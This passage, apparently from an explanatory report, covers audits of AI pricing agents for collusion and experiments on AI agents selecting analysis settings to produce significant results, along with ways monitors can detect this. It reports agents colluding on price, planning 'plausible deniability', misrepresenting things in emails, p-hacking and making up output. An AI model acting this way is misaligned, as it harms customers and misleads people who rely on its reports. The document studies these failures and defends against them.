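The audit also weakens one part of the earlier evidence from GPT-4, the tendency to follow a rival's last price. This tendency was about twice as strong in agents built on gpt-oss-20b whose instructions made only the current period count, so they had no reason to punish a rival. The test that found the tendency would also have missed the enforced cartel at $2, because neither price ever changed.

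The cause of an agent's high prices affects what a regulator should do. If the agent charges too much because of a habit or the currency, its owner can correct the instructions, and a cheaper competitor can win its customers in the meantime. If the agent punishes price cuts, competitors have less reason to undercut it.

The audit forces a single price cut for one period, so it can miss a firm that punishes only large or lasting cuts. It also needs a market that someone can copy. For an agent already in use, an auditor would have to build a replica of its market, or force cuts in some real markets and compare those markets with similar ones.

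### An audit that uses only a seller's records

A competition authority may have nothing but a record of a seller's prices and sales. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test for that situation, based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently. The test uses calibrated regret,

R = max over σ of the average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p],

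where p is the price the seller charged in each period and σ is any rule that replaces each price it used with another one. Rivals' prices stay as they were.

If both firms in the earlier market always charge $1.81, a seller's best replacement price is about $1.62, which would earn it $36.8 a period instead of $32.8. Its regret is the difference, which is $3.9 when calculated from the unrounded profits. If both charge $1.473, no replacement earns more, so the regret is zero. A seller that competes as well as it can should have low regret, and under the test, persistently high regret is a sign of collusion.

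The auditor chooses a regret threshold, r, and an error rate, α. Given enough data, a seller whose plausible regret (the regret the auditor can infer from its records) is at least 2r must fail with probability at least 1 − α, while sellers with low regret should pass. With a threshold of $1 and an error rate of 5%, a seller whose plausible regret is at least $2 would fail at least 95% of the time. The guarantee does not cover sellers between $1 and $2, including the seller at $1.81.

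The records must also show what other prices would have earned. A seller that has charged $1.81 every day has no sales figures for $1.62. The test is therefore designed so that a company can modify any good pricing algorithm to collect the necessary data. The modified algorithm has to run somewhat longer and has slightly more regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) bases the verdict on the highest regret compatible with the data, so gaps in the records count against the seller.

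The rule σ can replace each price separately because a simpler test, which compares the seller's profits with those from the best single price, would be too weak. A rival can manipulate an algorithm that passes only the simpler test into charging more than the competitive price.

Hartline and colleagues show that an algorithm can pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the example market, $1.81 would be exactly the competitive price if both firms' costs were $1.39. An auditor who could not check the real cost of $1 would find nothing wrong.

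The regret test also doesn't distinguish between the causes of a high price. It ignores how a rival would react, so a firm that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation has the same regret as one that charges the same price out of bad habit. It therefore tests for harm to customers more than for collusion. An authority could use it to choose which sellers to examine, then force price cuts in a replica to find the cause.

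### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down, using the same two versions of the instructions as before. The first was to warn the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market.

The second was a deduction from profit that grew with overcharging. In each period, a firm received

profit − φ × X,

where φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the average price, and X is the firm's accumulated overcharge. The agents did not know the formula and saw only the reduced profit. The design follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

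The third remedy was a new competitor that charged random prices around $1.47. Its arrival lowered the competitive price for the other two firms to about $1.38. These are the results from seven runs of each kind:

| Remedy | Average price, first version | Average price, second version | Runs above the competitive price, first version | Runs above the competitive price, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
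| None | $1.730 | $1.398 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.582 | $1.453 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.508 | $1.432 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| New competitor | $1.325 | $1.290 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

With the first version, the index fell from 0.57 to 0.24 after the warning and to 0.08 with damages. The second version had no problem to correct. Agents with that version charged slightly more under both remedies, though seven runs are too few to rule out chance.

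The new competitor had the largest effect, but some of it was ordinary competition. With the first version, the price fell 40 cents, of which 9 cents match the fall in the competitive price. The index for these runs, −0.37, exaggerates the result because a third seller narrows the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices from 45 cents to about 15. An average price only 4% below the competitive level therefore produces a large negative number.

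Damages look more practical than adding a seller, which a regulator can't easily do in every market. But to calculate the overcharge, the regulator has to know the competitive price, which depends on the firms' costs and demand. The simulation provided exact values for both. In a real market, a firm could overstate its costs to reduce its damages, just as it could to pass the regret test.

A fourth remedy may be to limit data sharing between competitors. In the experiments with mixed sellers, prices stayed closer to the competitive level when one agent had less data about past prices. Keppo and colleagues connect this to the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which concerned information sharing. They also suggest that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give competitors the same pricing objectives.

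### What the agents' reasoning adds

When agents make open agreements, their reasoning can be strong evidence of intent. In one Arena run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". With such reasoning, a reader can tell a deliberate scheme from a misunderstanding, which the prices alone would not show.

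Often less of an agent's reasoning is available to read. In their study of Arena emails, Li and colleagues used a second classifier to examine summaries of the reasoning behind 218 misaligned emails. It found explicit intent in 33 of them, mostly cases of collusion. It also found 69 emails that looked harmless but whose reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. Both figures are lower bounds, because the summaries may omit intent.

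When there is no agreement, what an agent writes does not reliably show how it would react to a price cut. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts. Agents built on open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. A monitor that searched for "price war" would have flagged both kinds of agent. The text can still influence prices, as the experiment with replaced notes showed, but finding out whether it does requires a rerun.

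*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the reasoning and pricing of nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The study measured separately whether a model stated its intentions truthfully and whether the factors in its reasoning drove its prices. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate but described its pricing inaccurately. The model that described its pricing most accurately also charged more than the competitive price in both kinds of market.

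## Thresholds and cut-offs chosen to get a result

In the pricing simulations, researchers could calculate what an honest seller would charge, but a data analysis often has no single correct setting. Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new courier is late less often than the old one. The agent has to decide which extreme delays to leave out as errors, which month to start from, and how many days past the due date counts as late. Each of these choices is a parameter in an ordinary call to run an analysis, and a competent analyst could defend several values for it.

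With three rules for outliers, four starting months and two definitions of "late", there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible analyses. If the couriers are equally good, each analysis has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, meaning a p-value below 0.05. If the 24 results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%.

The true chance is lower because all 24 analyses use the same deliveries, but it is still well above 5%. Every setting may be defensible, but an agent that runs all 24 analyses and reports the best one biases the result by choosing after seeing the results. Statisticians call this p-hacking. An analyst can introduce the same bias without bad intent, by looking for data errors while the result is disappointing and stopping once it looks right.

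### Counting results on each side of the line

Readers rarely know which settings an analyst tried, but p-hacking can leave a trace across many published results. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a z-statistic, and an absolute value above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. This threshold is only a convention, so without p-hacking, roughly as many results should fall just below it as just above. If analysts adjust their settings until they cross the threshold, results will bunch just above it.

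Suppose the band contains 110 results, 70 above the line and 40 below. If both sides are equally likely, the expected number above is 55, with a standard deviation of √(110 × ½ × ½) = 5.24. The test statistic is

z = (70 − 55)/5.24 = 2.86, or about 2.9.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 200. The calculation treats the results as independent, but papers often report several versions of the same finding. If this made the true margin of error 1.5 times as wide, z would fall to 1.9 and the split would no longer be significant.

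Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, in *Methods Matter*, collected 21,740 test results from 684 articles that 25 leading economics journals published in 2015 and 2018. They compared the numbers just above and just below the line, using z-statistics from 1.76 to 2.16:

| Method | How it estimates an effect | Surplus just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Assigns the treatment at random | None |
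| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases on either side of an eligibility cut-off | 3% |
| Instrumental variables | Uses an outside influence on who gets the treatment | 18% |
| Difference-in-differences | Compares how two groups change over time | 25% |

One possible reason for the differences is that some methods leave the analyst more choices. Brodeur and colleagues point to instrumental variables in particular, estimating that about 16% of insignificant results with that method had turned into significant ones, compared with 1.5% for randomised trials. The evidence on difference-in-differences is weaker, because its gap from randomised trials was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between fields and journals.

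Even without manipulation, more results can fall just above the significance threshold than just below it. If every study tested a real effect and had an 80% chance of detecting it, the upper half of this band would contain about 18% more results than the lower half. But the most common z-statistic would then be about 2.8, whereas for studies using instrumental variables it was about 2, right next to the threshold.

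A more serious objection is that selective publication produces the same pattern. If 70 honest results fell on each side of the line and 30 of those below it went unpublished, readers would see the same 70 above it and 40 below.

*Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined papers before publication to separate the two explanations. It used 20,206 test results from 705 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, including rejected papers and both the first and final drafts of accepted ones. Results in the first submissions already clustered around the significance thresholds, so the journal's selection could not fully explain the clustering. Reviewers favoured significant results, but editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results before review, and the overall process changed the distribution little.

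This traces the cause to the authors but doesn't prove that they adjusted their settings. In a survey of economists, about 30% said that in the past five years they had abandoned a study or not submitted a paper after finding no effect, which is also selective publication, carried out by the author. But 18% admitted having at least once excluded or recategorised data after seeing how this changed the results, and 26% had chosen control variables that way. Both practices probably contribute to the bunching. As with tests of digits and trade sizes, the pattern can't show which results are biased.

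### Running every defensible analysis

A specification curve, also called a multiverse analysis, is a way to check a single result. The analyst runs every defensible combination of settings and sorts the estimates from lowest to highest. Suppose the agent reports that the new courier is late 4 percentage points less often. If the 24 analyses range from 2 points worse to 4 points better, with a median of half a point better, the agent has reported the most favourable result available. The curve can also show which setting matters. If every improvement above 3 points comes from data starting in April, the company should find out what happened before April.

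*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for a study in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Across 342 analyses by 20 of the teams, 22% found a significant negative effect, 19% found a significant positive one, and the rest found neither, so a researcher could have picked a significant result in either direction.

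Someone has to list the settings first, and the list may be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from AI analysts' work fell outside a fixed list. One of the unlisted choices changed the conclusion. Padding the list with poor alternatives can also make a biased result look typical.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) replaces the list with analyses that AI agents generate. Its "m-value" is the chance that an analysis from this collection gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the collection. Some teams may have searched for strong results, or they may have used methods that the agents rarely tried.

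### AI agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether AI agents search for significance. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The prompt asked for one compelling, defensible finding and left the agent to choose the outcome, the participants to include and the control variables. A test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5% of the datasets. These are the shares in which each model reported a significant result:

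| Model | Significant results when nothing had an effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the 18 measurements were independent, choosing the best one would give a significant result in about 60% of datasets. The first three models exceeded that, so they probably varied other settings too, such as which participants to include.

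The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. Reviewing the code for errors would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Three of the models, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models, usually adjusted for the number of tests somewhere in their reports, typically counting more than 300. But no model returned the adjusted p-value as its main finding.

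Refusals depended on the task and the wording. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues supplied data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, and asked the agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value because it had looked at about 30 results. But the same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials.

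*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a similar inconsistency, which Asher and colleagues found when they gave two coding agents data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, but searched for such results when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

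In Balani and Panda's own experiment, the model received finished statistics, so it had no settings to choose. When pressed to find significance, it did not claim an effect in a large study that had found none. When a study was too small to settle the question, it was usually too confident that there was no effect. Pressure may therefore be more dangerous when the agent also runs the analysis.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that a prompt can change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates much. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the immigration question, then repeated the runs with an instruction to select results that fit the hypothesis. With the instruction, Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to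 26%. Codex did so in 5 of 20 runs, up from 3.

Miao and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing views on immigration, and the agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned views. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed a review of their methods by another AI model. Gunsilius and colleagues found the same effect of assigned views with Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

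The evidence is still limited. These experiments cover a few datasets, mostly from economics and social science, and most of the prompts pushed towards a particular kind of answer. The experiments do not measure how often agents search for statistically significant results in ordinary work, or test whether an agent would adjust a fraud threshold or a sales period to please a manager.

### Fixing the settings in advance

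A researcher who preregisters a study records the settings before seeing the results. Readers can then compare the cut-off used with the planned one, which the data alone would not reveal. If the plan excludes delays more than three standard deviations from the average, a cut-off of 2.5 is a visible departure that needs a reason. The planned test also keeps its 5% false-positive rate, because the analyst has only one result to report.

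A test fixed in advance can miss real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the simulated programme a modest effect on employment, such a test detected it in 79% of datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in all of them, but in 12 of 99 it had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect. Its higher rate is little evidence that it is better at detecting real effects, because it reported significant results almost as often when the programme had no effect.

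A plan also needs a rule for what result would count as support. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, 12 of Claude Code's 20 runs under the biased instruction had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 ended in a verdict for the hypothesis.

An agent can also write its plan after looking at the data. In the minimum-wage experiment, 94% of the agents inspected the data in the first tenth of their work. A company could prevent this by showing the agent only a description of the variables, storing its plan, and then releasing the data. Alternatively, the agent could explore one half of the data and test its chosen analysis on the other half, though the smaller sample would make real effects harder to detect.

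Sometimes the analyst should depart from the plan. If the planned period turns out to include a postal strike, leaving out those weeks may be right. Reporting the result with and without those weeks lets the reader see how much the change matters.

### What a monitor can recompute

With the data and the code, a monitor can rerun the analysis and check the reported number. This would catch made-up results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that, under pressure to confirm a published result, made up output for analyses they could not complete. The monitor can also change one setting at a time. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with the minimum-wage analyses and found that agents chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not.

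Even the final code may not show every analysis an agent tried. In that experiment, 97.9% of the agents ran an analysis before they wrote any script, so a monitor would need a log of every command to count the attempts.

If the monitor can also run the agent with its original prompt, it can use a counterfactual test. In the minimum-wage experiment, GPT-6-Luna had reported that the higher wage increased employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. Gunsilius and colleagues drew 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants and sorted them by whether the agent's analysis gave a p-value at least that low. They then had the agent start afresh on each sample. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, so its choice depended partly on the result. The corrected p-value is

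(0.0252 × 0.126)/(0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043.

The corrected p-value could be as high as 0.052 given the limited number of reruns, so the finding is no longer clearly significant. In the simulated trials with no effect, the same correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 reruns per dataset. A version with 240 reruns detected the modest employment effect only 49.5% of the time. The method also works only if the agent chooses the same analysis again reasonably often, and in 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect it never did.

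Rerunning an agent can reveal a search that a specification curve would miss. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna chose an analysis with an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. But in reruns where the data made that analysis look at least as significant as the original, the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose it as it was overall. The agent had described its comparison of six outcomes as a "breadth check", then picked one because it had "the clearest negative estimate".

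A monitor that has only the final call can do much less. It can see that the agent excluded delays beyond 2.5 standard deviations, started in April and counted three days as late, and it can check those values against a permitted range, or against a plan if one exists. It cannot calculate the result with a cut-off of 3, or tell whether the agent tried the other 23 combinations first. Earlier calls may help a little. If the agent used a cut-off of 3 in its last 50 reports and 2.5 in this one, the company has a reason to ask for the data.
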